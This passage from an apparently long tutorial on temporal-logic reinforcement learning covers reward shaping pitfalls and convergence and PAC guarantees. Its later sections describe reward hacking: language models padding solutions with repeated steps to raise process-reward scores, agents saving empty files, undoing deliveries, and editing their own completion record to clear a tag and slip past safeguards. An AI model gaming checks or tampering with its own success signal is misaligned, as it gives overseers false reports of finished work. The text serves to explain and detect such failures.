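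The potential may also change during training, for example because a neural network estimates it. The terms then cancel only if the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount added when it arrived. Suppose the robot enters room D when the room's potential is 9, and an update lowers the potential to 7 before the robot leaves. The robot keeps the difference of 2. If the estimate keeps rising and falling in this way, the robot can gain reward on every lap. To prevent this, the training program can store the potential at each arrival and subtract the stored amount on departure.

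*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, uses changing potentials to convert any extra reward into a potential-based one. The potentials are defined on state-action pairs, so the total that remains after cancellation is −Φ(s_0, a_0), which depends on the first action. If the designer recommends driving by giving it a potential of 0.1, the shaped value of driving falls from 0.9375 to 0.8375, below the 0.9 for the stairs. A robot that picked the action with the highest shaped value would therefore take the stairs, against the designer's advice. To avoid this, it has to add the potentials back before comparing the actions.

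Shaping causes a different problem when the agent maximises its average reward per step. It penalises time spent in promising states, because the long-run average of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is −(1 − γ) times the average potential. A courier that always drives and returns for the next parcel completes a delivery every 3.67 steps on average, so its average task reward is 0.273. If the potentials are 0 at the depot, 3 in the hall and 6 after delivery, its average potential is 3, and with γ = 0.9 shaping lowers its average reward by 0.3, to −0.027. Idling at the depot is better because it earns 0.

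When the agent maximizes average reward, the remedy is to leave out γ, although doing so was a mistake with discounted rewards. Over n steps, the differences then add up to Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0), so their average tends to zero as n grows. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jiang et al., 2021) proves that, under standard assumptions, the agent can still recover the policy that is optimal for the original average reward. Its method also constructs the shaping reward automatically from a temporal-logic formula, so the designer doesn't have to invent a potential.

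### Progress measured by an automaton

When a task has several stages, the automaton that tracks the requirement can supply the potential. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) describes methods that count how many transitions remain before an accepting state and reward actions that bring the agent closer to one. If such a method does not penalize moves away from accepting states, the agent can collect reward repeatedly by moving away and coming back, as in the bicycle example.

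For example, suppose the robot must repeatedly visit the north door and then the south door, without returning to the depot between the two. At the start, the automaton is two transitions from completing a round. Visiting the north door reduces this distance to one, but returning to the depot raises it back to two. If the robot earns 1 each time the distance falls, it can go back and forth between the depot and the north door forever, and the south customer never receives anything. If the potential is minus the distance and there is no discounting, returning to the depot earns −1, which cancels the 1 earned by visiting the north door.

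Completing a round also subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, because the automaton goes back to distance two, but the robot still receives the task reward for the round.

With discounting, an agent gets a positive shaping reward for waiting in a state with negative potential. At distance two, where the potential is −2, and with γ = 0.9, the reward is 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 per step. In an infinite run, these rewards cannot change the optimal policy, but they may encourage an untrained agent to stand still. Adding 2 to every potential removes this reward without changing the optimal policy.

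An automaton can also register progress when the agent has reached a dead end. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, study tasks whose stages form a graph without loops, so an agent cannot gain reward by cycling between stages. In one example, a robot in a nine-room building has to pass through a middle region to reach its goal. Part of that region is a trap, and a robot that enters the trap has completed the first stage but can never complete the next.

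Their program, AutoSpec, trains a policy for each stage and identifies stages with a success rate below a chosen threshold. It then uses sampled runs to narrow the target or safe region, add a waypoint, exclude starting states from which the robot failed, or find another path. In the nine-room example, it removes the trap from the middle region. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the refined requirement also satisfies the original one.

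Brindise and colleagues track whether each part of a formula is true, false or open. If an agent has to collect keys A and B, "eventually collect key A" becomes true when the agent picks up that key and stays true afterwards, so a designer could reward this change without creating a loop that the agent can repeat for more reward. But "deliver infinitely often" remains open however many parcels a robot delivers, because no finite run can prove it true or false. For a repeated task, the designer needs an automaton that starts a new round after each delivery.

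Progress rewards can also come from signal temporal logic, which describes measured quantities and can include deadlines. Its robustness score measures how strongly a run satisfies a requirement. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, warn that a policy can have a high average score by doing very well on a few runs, even if it fails on many others. They instead derive a reward from an automaton with clocks and prove that any policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the requirement with probability 1. In simulations with long tasks, policies trained on this reward satisfied the requirements more often than policies trained on robustness scores.

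### Language models that repeat their steps

A language model may write many lines of a mathematics solution before anyone can check the answer. To give it earlier feedback, developers train a second model, a process reward model, to score each step. Adding up these scores lets the language model earn more reward by writing extra steps, just as a soccer robot rewarded for every touch of the ball can earn more by touching it repeatedly.

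In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao and colleagues added such scores to a reward for a correct final answer. They used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Adding the scores sometimes led to worse results than rewarding correct answers alone. The models had learned to repeat reasoning steps that were correct but unnecessary.

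Suppose a model receives a reward of 0.9 for each correct step and 1 for a correct answer. A six-step solution then collects 5.4 for its steps, and repeating one of those lines twenty more times adds 18 without bringing the model any closer to the answer. As with the boat's score, this loop doesn't show up as a repeated state, because the full text keeps growing.

Gao and colleagues tried two fixes, Clipping and Delta. Clipping caps each step's score and subtracts the cap, so no step can earn more than zero. Delta uses the differences between the scores of neighbouring steps. These differences telescope when summed, so a model can't raise the total without limit by adding steps. Training with a carefully designed combination of rewards improved all the models they evaluated.

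*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) proposes a different fix, called PURE, which values a solution by its lowest future step score instead of the sum. If the lowest score is 0.6, adding twenty steps that score 0.9 leaves the value at 0.6. In experiments on three base models, PURE matched the reasoning performance of training on checkable answers with about 30 per cent of the training steps. Summing the scores made training collapse almost immediately.

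The minimum does not prevent every kind of reward hacking. A response with only one step, or with no real reasoning, contains little for the process reward model to penalize. Cheng and colleagues saw models produce such responses, or keep thinking without solving the problem. Adding about 10 per cent checkable rewards reduced the hacking further. The best resulting model, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 53.3 per cent accuracy across five benchmarks.

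## When a learner is guaranteed to find a finishing policy

A well-chosen reward makes the finishing policy optimal, and progress rewards can help a learner find it sooner, but neither guarantees that the learner will find it. Researchers have proved guarantees of three kinds:

- Convergence in the limit means that the learned policy almost surely gets as close as we like to the best possible one if training goes on long enough. It sets no date.
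- A PAC guarantee gives a number of samples after which the learned policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.
- Low regret means that the learner loses little while it trains. Regret is the best possible chance of success minus that of the policy in use, added up over all training episodes. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, call a learner regret-free if its average regret per episode tends to zero.

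Low average regret does not imply convergence. Suppose a courier always delivers when it drives but delivers only nine times in ten when it takes the stairs, so each episode on the stairs adds 0.1 to the regret. A learner takes the stairs in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and drives in all the others. After 10,000 episodes it has taken the stairs 100 times, so its total regret is 10 and its average regret is 0.001. The average tends to zero, but the learner keeps returning to the stairs forever.

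### Q-learning with a table of values

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then replaces its estimate Q(s, a) with

(1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where the step size α is between 0 and 1. The standard convergence theorem, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) proves, applies to a finite MDP with bounded rewards and γ below 1. The estimates almost surely converge to Q* if

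- the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often
- the step sizes for each state and action add up to infinity
- the squares of these step sizes have a finite sum.

A step size of 1/n at the nth try meets both conditions on step sizes. A constant step size of 0.1 doesn't, because the squares of the steps add up to infinity. With that step size, the estimate for the stairs keeps fluctuating around 0.9, because every fall lowers it by a tenth. Step sizes can also shrink too fast. With 1/(n + 1)² at the nth try, the initial guess keeps half of its weight forever. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) shows in general that if the step sizes since some moment add up to x, everything the learner saw before that moment has a combined weight of at most e^(−x). This bound tends to zero only if x grows without limit.

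The theorem also depends on discounting. Suppose every estimate is within D of its true value. The term in square brackets is wrong by at most γD on average, because it multiplies the next state's estimate by γ. After enough updates, the random variation averages out and all the estimates are within about γD of the truth. Repeating the argument gives γ²D, γ³D and so on. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives a full convergence proof that the theorem prover Lean 4 checks line by line.

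Once the estimates are accurate enough, picking the action with the highest estimate is optimal. For the courier in the hall with γ = 0.9, driving has a value of 0.9375 and the stairs 0.9, so the policy still picks driving if each estimate is off by up to 0.018. But the theorem concerns only the reward the learner receives, and with γ = 0.5, Q-learning is equally guaranteed to converge on the stairs.

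To try every action infinitely often, the robot has to keep taking the stairs now and then, and someone has to put it back at the start after each fall. If it picks a random action on a tenth of its steps in the hall and otherwise drives, it falls in about 0.56 per cent of episodes, however long it trains. The learned policy converges, but the regret from the episodes the robot runs grows in proportion to their number.

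A discount factor γ closer to 1 makes the reward match the task more closely but slows learning. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* notes that the number of samples classical Q-learning needs grows faster with the effective horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, than the number needed by methods that build a model of the MDP.

Without discounting, γD is no smaller than D, so the argument fails. In the annexe, for example, an overestimate of the value of waiting can sustain itself forever. For long-run average rewards, Alur and colleagues point to variants of Q-learning that converge under some assumptions about the MDP.

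### A transition too rare to see

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved that no learner can have a PAC guarantee for "eventually reach the goal". The proof uses a pair of MDPs that a learner cannot tell apart. In a version for the courier, the robot stands at a closed door with two identical buttons. Each press of one button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the other jams it forever with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The left button opens the door in one MDP, and the right button opens it in the other.

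A robot that keeps pressing the correct button almost surely gets through, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button never does. But until a press has an effect, the learner sees the same thing in both MDPs, so it has no basis for preferring either button. Any policy's chances of success in the two MDPs add up to at most 1, so no policy can be nearly optimal in both.

The chance that N presses reveal anything is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If they reveal nothing, the learner must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two MDPs. To keep the probability of error below δ, it therefore needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) presses.

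| p | Chance that 1,000 presses reveal the difference | Fewest presses for 90 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 16 |
| 0.01 | 99.996% | 161 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | about 1.6 million |

For any number of samples the designer fixes in advance, there is a value of p that makes it too small. This holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without having to reach that state first.

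### Which requirements a finite number of samples can settle

Yang and colleagues extended the argument to every requirement in linear temporal logic, the logic with the operators F and G. They proved that a requirement is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that after some fixed number of steps every run has either met or violated it for good. "Deliver within fifty steps" is finitary, but "eventually deliver" and "never take the stairs" are not, so the result rules out a PAC guarantee for safety requirements as well as for liveness.

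The extension works because every requirement that isn't finitary has a loop that gives one verdict if repeated forever, but can still lead to the opposite verdict if left after any finite number of repetitions. For "eventually deliver", the loop is waiting in the hall. A robot fails if it waits forever, but it can wait any finite number of times and still deliver. For "never take the stairs", a robot can go round a safe loop any number of times and then take the stairs. Yang and colleagues attach such a loop to their pair of MDPs so that meeting the requirement means pressing the correct button.

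They also tested published algorithms, including those of Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt and colleagues. One test used the two-button problem, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they trained repeatedly and measured the share of runs in which the policy came within 0.1 of the best chance of success. For every p, this share rose from 0 to 100 per cent as the number of samples grew, but the number needed to reach 90 per cent increased steeply as p fell. A designer who doesn't know p therefore can't tell whether a given training run is long enough.

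Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety or reachability. In their safety example, one of two actions keeps the agent safe forever, and the other has a tiny chance δ at each step of leading to an unsafe state. Two MDPs that differ only in which action is safe share no near-optimal policy, but a learner will probably see identical transitions in both.

### Deadlines and discounting

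A PAC guarantee is possible for discounted rewards because late events have little effect on the score. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved that uniform continuity of the objective is enough for such a guarantee. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps H such that the scores of any two runs that agree for the first H steps differ by at most that tolerance. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, agreement for 688 steps keeps the scores within 0.001 of each other. "Eventually deliver" has no such H, because two runs can agree for any number of steps before one delivers and the other never does.

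Their theorem also covers the reward that Bozkurt and colleagues use, for any fixed values of its two discount factors. But the guarantee then applies to the discounted reward, and a policy that is nearly optimal for that reward may still have a low chance of finishing.

A deadline has a similar drawback. Suppose the robot must open the door within 1,000 presses and p is one in a million. The correct button then succeeds with probability about 0.001 and the wrong one with probability 0. A learner that aims to be within 0.01 of the best success probability can choose either button and still meet its guarantee, even though the wrong one jams the door.

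A deadline can also make it worthwhile for the robot to take risks it would otherwise avoid. On the last permitted step in the hall, the stairs succeed with probability 0.9 and driving with probability 0.6. The best policy therefore drives until one step is left and then takes the stairs. The robot falls in 4 per cent of runs with a limit of two steps, and in about one run in 40,000 with a limit of ten. The designer should set the deadline well beyond the time the task normally takes, which means knowing roughly how long that is.

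### What a lower bound on p_min adds

If the learner knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least p, it can conclude that a transition doesn't exist after enough samples without it. The chance of missing a possible transition in n tries is at most (1 − p)^n. For the courier, whose p_min is 0.1, trying the stairs 44 times has at least a 99 per cent chance of revealing that they can lead to a fall.

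When some policy finishes almost surely, the learner can find one by running the almost-sure reachability algorithm on its list of possible transitions alone. When every policy carries some risk of not finishing, the learner must also estimate the transition probabilities, which takes far more data. To estimate one probability to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, a standard bound requires about 26,500 tries.

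Palasamudram and colleagues build on a PAC algorithm of this kind for reachability that Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger published in 2019. According to Yang and colleagues (2021), that algorithm can also run for a fixed time and return a policy with a bound on how far the policy is from the best one. In the worst case the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

A designer who wrote the simulator may be able to find p_min in its code. For a physical robot, p_min is usually a guess, and an overestimate is dangerous. If the designer assumes 0.1 but driving wrecks the robot one time in 1,000, there is a 96 per cent chance that 44 tries will include no wreck. The learner will then report with 99 per cent confidence that driving is safe.

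### Knowing how long to watch

Other guarantees rely on knowing how many steps it takes before a run shows what it will do forever. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) defines such a number, the ε-recurrence time, which plays the role that a mixing time plays for average rewards. For a fixed policy, it is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run's first T steps include at least two visits to each state in the group where the run finally settles. For an MDP, it is the largest such T over all policies that choose one fixed action in each state.

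For a single delivery from the depot and ε = 0.01, eight steps are enough. The robot enters the hall, tries to drive up to six times, and then stays at the customer's door for one step. Perez and colleagues also give an upper limit based on p_min, for designers who don't know T. For the courier's six states and p_min = 0.1, that limit is about 64 million steps. Knowing how long the task takes can therefore be much more useful than knowing p_min.

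Their algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until an action has had k tries, the algorithm assumes that it leads straight to success, which steers the policy toward such actions. The algorithm computes the best policy under these assumptions, runs it for T steps from the start, updates the counts and repeats. It stops when the current policy cannot reach any action with fewer than k tries within T steps. With high probability, the resulting policy's chance of success is within 6ε of the best, and the number of samples grows only polynomially with T, the size of the MDP, 1/ε and 1/δ.

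For reachability, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee showed in 2024 that a bound on the expected conditional distance is enough for a guarantee. This distance is the average number of steps to the goal among runs that reach it. If the average is 10, at most 1 per cent of successful runs take more than 1,000 steps, so the learner can stop every run at 1,000 steps and miss few successes.

### Guessing p_min and halving the guess

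Palasamudram and colleagues give an algorithm for reachability that needs none of these numbers. It gives up the PAC guarantee but still ends up with an optimal policy. The algorithm works in stages, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. It sets three numbers to 1/2^k. These are its guess for p_min, the error ε it will tolerate in the policy's chance of success, and the probability δ with which the stage may fail.
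2. It simulates a number of runs from the start. At each step it picks a random action with some fixed probability, and otherwise an action that looked best in the previous stage. A run ends at the goal or when it appears to be stuck in an end component.
3. It builds a model from all the runs so far, collapses the end components and applies bounded value iteration. Any probability that the data leave unaccounted for counts as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound.
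4. It outputs the policy that looks best in this model and goes on to the next stage.

To decide that a run is stuck, the learner looks for a set of states and actions that no observed transition leaves. It then checks whether it has tried each of these actions often enough to have seen a way out if there were one. For a guess of p and an error of δ, it needs to try each action at least ln(δ)/ln(1 − p) times. With p = 0.01 and a 1 per cent error, 459 tries are enough.

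The learner can get this wrong in early stages. At stage 2 it guesses p = 1/4, and for a 1 per cent error it needs only 17 tries. A door that opens on one press in a hundred would stay closed for all 17 presses 84 per cent of the time, and the learner would then treat it as a wall. In later stages the learner makes more tries and corrects the mistake.

The proof that the algorithm eventually gets everything right has three parts, which we can follow for the courier:

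- At stage 4 the guess is 1/16, which is below the true p_min of 0.1. From then on, with enough simulations, the policy from stage k is within 1/2^k of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
- At stage 5 the tolerated error is 1/32. The second-best chance of delivering from the depot, among policies with one fixed action per state, is 0.95. No such policy lies between 0.95 and 1, so one that is within 1/32 of the best must be exactly optimal.
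- From stage 5 on, the failure probabilities are at most 1/32, 1/64, 1/128 and so on, which add up to 1/16. The expected number of failed stages from then on is therefore at most 1/16, so the probability of infinitely many failures is zero.

There is therefore almost surely a stage after which every policy is optimal. The finite sum of the failure probabilities matters because if stage k failed with probability 1/k, independently of the others, the sum would be infinite and failures would almost surely never stop.

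But the designer can't tell when the last bad stage has passed, since that depends on p_min and on the gap between the best policy and the next best. Palasamudram and colleagues also call the number of simulations that the proof requires "astronomically large". For the courier at stage 5, their formula gives about 10^22 samples of every transition. Their program makes three changes that the theorem does not cover. It uses a number of simulations that grows with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states it has found, replaces the full check for stuck runs with a rule of thumb, and stops when the bounds no longer improve by more than a set amount.

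The program still did well on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each. The policies reached the best possible chance of success, or came within 0.01 of it, at a median of stage 2. A selection of the results shows how much the benchmarks varied:

| Benchmark | States | Share of states visited | Best chance of success | Stage at which the policy settled | Samples by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
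| IJ 3 | 7 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | 46% | 1 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 3.9% | 1 | 2 | 453,868 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 93% | 0.50 | 2 | 569 million |
| Pacman | 498 | 47% | 0.55 | 7 | 10 million |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 14% | 0 | 1 | 11,732 |

Zeroconf is a weak test because no policy can succeed there, which makes every policy optimal. In the more informative dining philosophers example, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds on its chance of success began to converge only around stage 16. A designer who stopped at stage 2 would have had no proof that the policy was optimal, but waiting for the bounds to confirm it would have added about 14 stages of training without improving the policy.

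### Convergence through average rewards, and low regret

The average-reward translation in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* led to the first proof that a learner can, in the limit, find optimal policies for all temporal-logic requirements. The algorithm approximately solves a sequence of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1. The proof does not need the assumptions that earlier convergence proofs for average rewards made about the Markov chains that policies produce. Product MDPs often violate those assumptions.

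Palasamudram and colleagues argue that their result is stronger because it guarantees policies that are exactly optimal from some stage on, not just policies whose chance of success approaches the maximum. This difference disappears for any learner that outputs only policies with one fixed action per state, because there are finitely many such policies and their chances of success can approach the maximum only by eventually equalling it. A clearer advantage of the staged algorithm is that its proof relates the stage from which the policies are optimal to properties of the MDP. Palasamudram and colleagues have also run their algorithm, whereas the average-reward method remained theoretical.

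Majumdar and colleagues bound the regret instead. Their main algorithm handles tasks in which the agent must reach a goal and avoid certain states on the way. In each episode it

- works out a range for every transition probability from the data so far
- chooses the policy that would do best if the true probabilities were the most favourable ones in these ranges
- follows this policy until a deadline set for that episode, then returns to the start.

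The deadline keeps the robot from spending the rest of its training in a dead end. Majumdar and colleagues prove that episodes that overrun their deadlines become rare enough for the total regret over K episodes to grow only in proportion to √K. Cutting the average regret to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many episodes. An earlier method for stochastic shortest paths assumes positive costs and a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1. Its developers argue that both assumptions can be relaxed, but Majumdar and colleagues say that its regret then grows with K^(2/3), so the same improvement takes 1,000 times as many episodes. They also say that the workarounds do not work for regret measured by the chance of success.

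For other temporal-logic requirements, the learner must first find out which transitions are possible, which again requires a lower bound on p_min. In return, the designer can stop the learning once the bound on the average regret is small enough, because the policies used so far were then nearly optimal on average, with a confidence that the designer chooses. On a grid world, the method converged in fewer episodes than the PAC algorithm of Perez and colleagues.

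### Neural networks and shortened episodes

All these guarantees are for finite MDPs in which the learner keeps a separate record for each state. In a neural network, an update that corrects one state's value also changes the values of others, so errors can grow. Suppose a network has a single weight w and estimates the values of two states as w and 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. The agent keeps moving from the first state to the second, and the learner updates only the first state's value. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, so with a step size of 0.1, each update changes w to 1.08w. After 100 updates, the weight is about 2,200 times as large as at the start. With a table, the first state's value would settle at 0.9 times the second's.

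Proofs for approximate values cover narrower cases. Zhang's computer-checked results include one for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the values of a fixed policy as weighted sums of given features but does not look for a better policy. *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026) proves convergence for a learner with continuous states, but assumes that the exploring agent's long-run behaviour is the same wherever it starts. A courier that can end up forever at either the customer's door or the bottom of the stairs violates this assumption, unless someone keeps returning it to the depot.

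Training programs also cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps. Tabular Q-learning still converges as before if the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often and the program treats the cut as an interruption, so that the last update still includes γ times the estimated value of the next state. If the program treats the cut as the end of the task, the values change. For example, if every episode starts in the hall and lasts one step, driving is worth 0.6 and the stairs 0.9, so the learner converges on the stairs. If the customer is 500 steps from the depot, where every episode starts, and the cut comes after 200 steps, the robot never receives a reward for delivering.

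No theorem described above guarantees that a neural network trained on shortened episodes will find a finishing policy, even if one exists and the reward has the right optimum. Palasamudram and colleagues leave open how to extend their method to learners that build no model of the MDP, which include most deep reinforcement learning methods. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, considers the existing temporal-logic methods with optimality guarantees impractical even where their proofs apply, because they need too many samples and designers have no clear way to choose the key parameters. None of these results shows whether further training would remove the blockages that remained in Yaacov's single-lane bridge experiment, or how much training that would take.

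## Clearing the tag without completing the task

The guarantees so far cover only the must-finish tag (a goal state or a marked transition), not whether the parcel is delivered. A learner can therefore find the optimal policy for a correct liveness reward and still fail to deliver the parcel. The table shows four ways a courier can do this, followed by a policy that does deliver it.

| What the courier does | Tag off infinitely often (G F ¬tag) | Tag eventually off for good (F G ¬tag) | Customer ends up with the parcel |
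|---|---|---|---|
| idles at the depot, where the tag is off | yes | yes | no |
| drops the parcel in the hall, where an empty gripper clears the tag | yes | yes | no |
| writes "delivered" in the record that sets the tag | yes | yes | no |
| hands the parcel over and takes it back, again and again | yes | no | no |
| hands the parcel over and leaves it there | yes | yes | yes |

### Never taking the task on

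Suppose a server must eventually answer every request, written G (request → F answer). If the server blocks all requests, it satisfies this rule in every run. This is vacuous satisfaction, where a requirement holds only because the situation it applies to never arises. The same can happen in a behavioral program if the arbiter never selects the request event, because the thread that would switch on the must-finish tag never advances. An agent that maximises the must-finish reward has an incentive to avoid the request event, since time in tagged states lowers its return.

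When a model checker finds a violation, it shows the user a run that breaks the rule. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, Kupferman and Vardi (1999) point out that most model checkers show nothing when the rule holds, so a mistake in the rule itself can go unnoticed. They built on earlier work by Beer and colleagues to develop a general way to detect vacuous satisfaction.

The test replaces one part of the formula with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy, then checks the server against the new formula. Replacing "F answer" with "false" gives G (request → false), which means no request ever arrives. If the server satisfies this too, its answers played no part in the original result. Replacing "request" with "true" gives G F answer. A server that satisfies this keeps sending answers whether or not requests arrive. One replacement per part is enough here because each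 part occurs only once in the formula.

The corresponding check for a trained courier is whether its policy ever accepts a parcel. But a courier passes this check even if it accepts one parcel and then idles forever, or accepts parcels only for the house next door. The designer should therefore also measure the share of offered parcels that the courier accepts.

The fix is to switch the tag on when the customer places the order, instead of when the robot accepts the parcel. If an order is already waiting at the depot, accepting it is then worth 0.9 × 0.9375, or about 0.844, and idling forever is worth 0, so the robot no longer prefers to idle.

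This works only if the robot cannot prevent orders from arriving, for example by switching off the telephone. The stricter requirement may also be impossible to meet, for example if a customer can be reached only by stairs. The designer can let the robot clear the tag by refusing such orders, but then the robot can earn the full refund of 1 immediately by refusing every order. If refusing earns a smaller reward, say 0.5, the robot accepts an order whenever the expected discounted refund from accepting it is above 0.5.

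### A tag that tracks the wrong thing

Suppose an agent has to write a report, and its must-finish tag clears when a file with the right name exists. Writing the report takes ten steps, so with γ = 0.9 the discounted reward for clearing the tag is 0.9⁹, or about 0.387. Saving an empty file takes one step, so the reward is 1. Q-learning's convergence theorem therefore guarantees that the agent will learn to save the empty file.

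The theorems about the tag still hold when the agent clears it without completing the task. The definition of a live run, the reward and the proofs use only L(s), which is 1 when the tag is on. Let D(s) be 1 when the task is actually unfinished. If we change D but not L, the learner sees the same transitions and rewards, and every proof still holds. The theorems therefore cannot imply anything about whether the task is finished.

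To draw conclusions about the task, the designer has to show separately that the tag is on in every reachable state where the task is unfinished, so that it can go off only when the task is done. The opposite error is a tag that stays on after the work is complete. This doesn't cause unfinished work to be counted as finished, but it can make a finished task look impossible or keep the agent working on a report that needs no more work.

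A designer can detect this by checking whether the task is complete each time the agent clears the tag. The designer has to check the trained policy as well as the untrained one. Suppose an untrained agent leaves the task incomplete in one of every 1,000 cases where it clears the tag. A designer who inspects 100 of those cases has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. Training may then teach the agent to clear the tag without completing the task every time, because that is the fastest way to clear it.

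### An agent that can write to its own tag

The courier's tag might depend on a delivery record that the robot can edit. In the hall, writing "delivered" brings the refund immediately and has a value of 1, compared with 0.9375 for driving. Requiring a signature, a photograph and a weight reading as proof of delivery does not help, because the robot could still overwrite the result.

If the robot can edit the record from anywhere, the safeguards that designers compute from the tag also stop working. A robot stuck at the bottom of the stairs can still write "delivered", so the almost-sure reachability algorithm no longer classifies that state as a dead end. The event-selection rule no longer excludes anything, because the robot can still trigger the tag after any event. Both would now let the robot take the stairs even if it always fell.

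The designer can detect tampering by recomputing the tag from evidence the robot cannot change, such as the customer's confirmation, and comparing the result with the record. The designer can also test for it by removing the robot's permission to edit the record. If the success rate then falls sharply, the robot was probably relying on that permission.

### Work that the agent undoes

The definition of a live run in *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* requires a must-finish tag to be off for only a single step at a time, so a robot that keeps handing over the same parcel and taking it back has a live run.

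An agent that maximises the must-finish reward would deliver the parcel and leave it there, which gives a return of 1 starting with the parcel in hand. Repeatedly handing it over and taking it back gives 1 − 0.9 + 0.9² − ..., or about 0.526. But the event-selection rule permits this alternation, because at the customer's door the running total is 0 and taking the parcel back has a value of −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, which is above the threshold of −1. An arbiter that chooses at random between staying and taking the parcel back will almost surely take it back infinitely often.

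Requiring F G ¬tag forbids this. For the freight trains at the level crossing, the two formulas are equivalent, because after the third train the thread reaches a final state with the tag off, and nothing can switch it on again.

However, F G ¬tag rules out work that is later undone only if undoing it switches the tag back on. A thread that waits for a handover and then ends keeps its tag off even if the robot takes the parcel back a minute later. The tag has to depend on where the parcel is now rather than on whether a handover once took place.

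For repeated deliveries, F G ¬tag is too strong, because the tag must come back on for each new parcel. The designer can instead keep the infinitely-often requirement and add a safety requirement that the robot never takes back a parcel it has handed over. A behavioral program can enforce this by blocking the take-back event. To detect whether a trained policy undoes its deliveries, someone has to check the parcel again some time after the tag goes off.

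### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that covers proxy tags and tampering. Take an MDP, a set of policies and two rewards, and let J_1(π) and J_2(π) be the expected returns of policy π under each. The rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′).

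Let J_1 be the return from the tag's reward and J_2 the return from a reward that measures what the designer wants. The two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises J_1 and lowers J_2. If they are unhackable, no change of policy that raises one return can lower the other.

Their main theorem shows that unhackable pairs of rewards are rare. If the set contains every policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

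For example, suppose a robot with a binary tag makes a single decision, which is whether to give a parcel to the customer, leave it with a neighbour or send it back. Either of the first two options clears the tag, but the designer considers leaving the parcel with the neighbour only 0.6 times as good as giving it to the customer.

| Policy | Return from the tag | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|
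| always the customer | 1 | 1 |
| always the neighbour | 1 | 0.6 |
| always send it back | 0 | 0 |
| customer 70%, send it back 30% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Among policies that always do the same thing, the tag creates a tie between the customer and the neighbour but never reverses the designer's order. However, the tag ranks the neighbour above the mixed policy, while the designer prefers the mixed policy. A binary tag gives the same reward for every way of clearing it, so it is hackable whenever the designer prefers one of those ways to another.

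Considering only high-scoring policies does not help, because Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best return. In the example, a robot that serves the customer 96 per cent of the time and otherwise sends the parcel back scores 0.96 on both measures, which is still lower than the neighbour policy's score on the tag and higher than its score on value.

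If the set of policies is finite, however, as it is when the agent must choose one fixed action in each state, unhackable rewards that rank policies differently always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning only two of them is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A designer with several must-finish tasks may therefore be able to leave one of them out of the reward without making it hackable, but not two.

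Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They note that a reward could in principle forbid all tampering if the state recorded its effects. They also call their definition arguably too strict, because a single reversed pair makes a reward hackable even if no learner would ever find it. We have to observe agents to learn how often they exploit such rewards.

### Coding agents that must pass tests

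Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands. Their equivalent of a must-finish tag is often a test suite, since a task counts as unfinished until all the tests pass.

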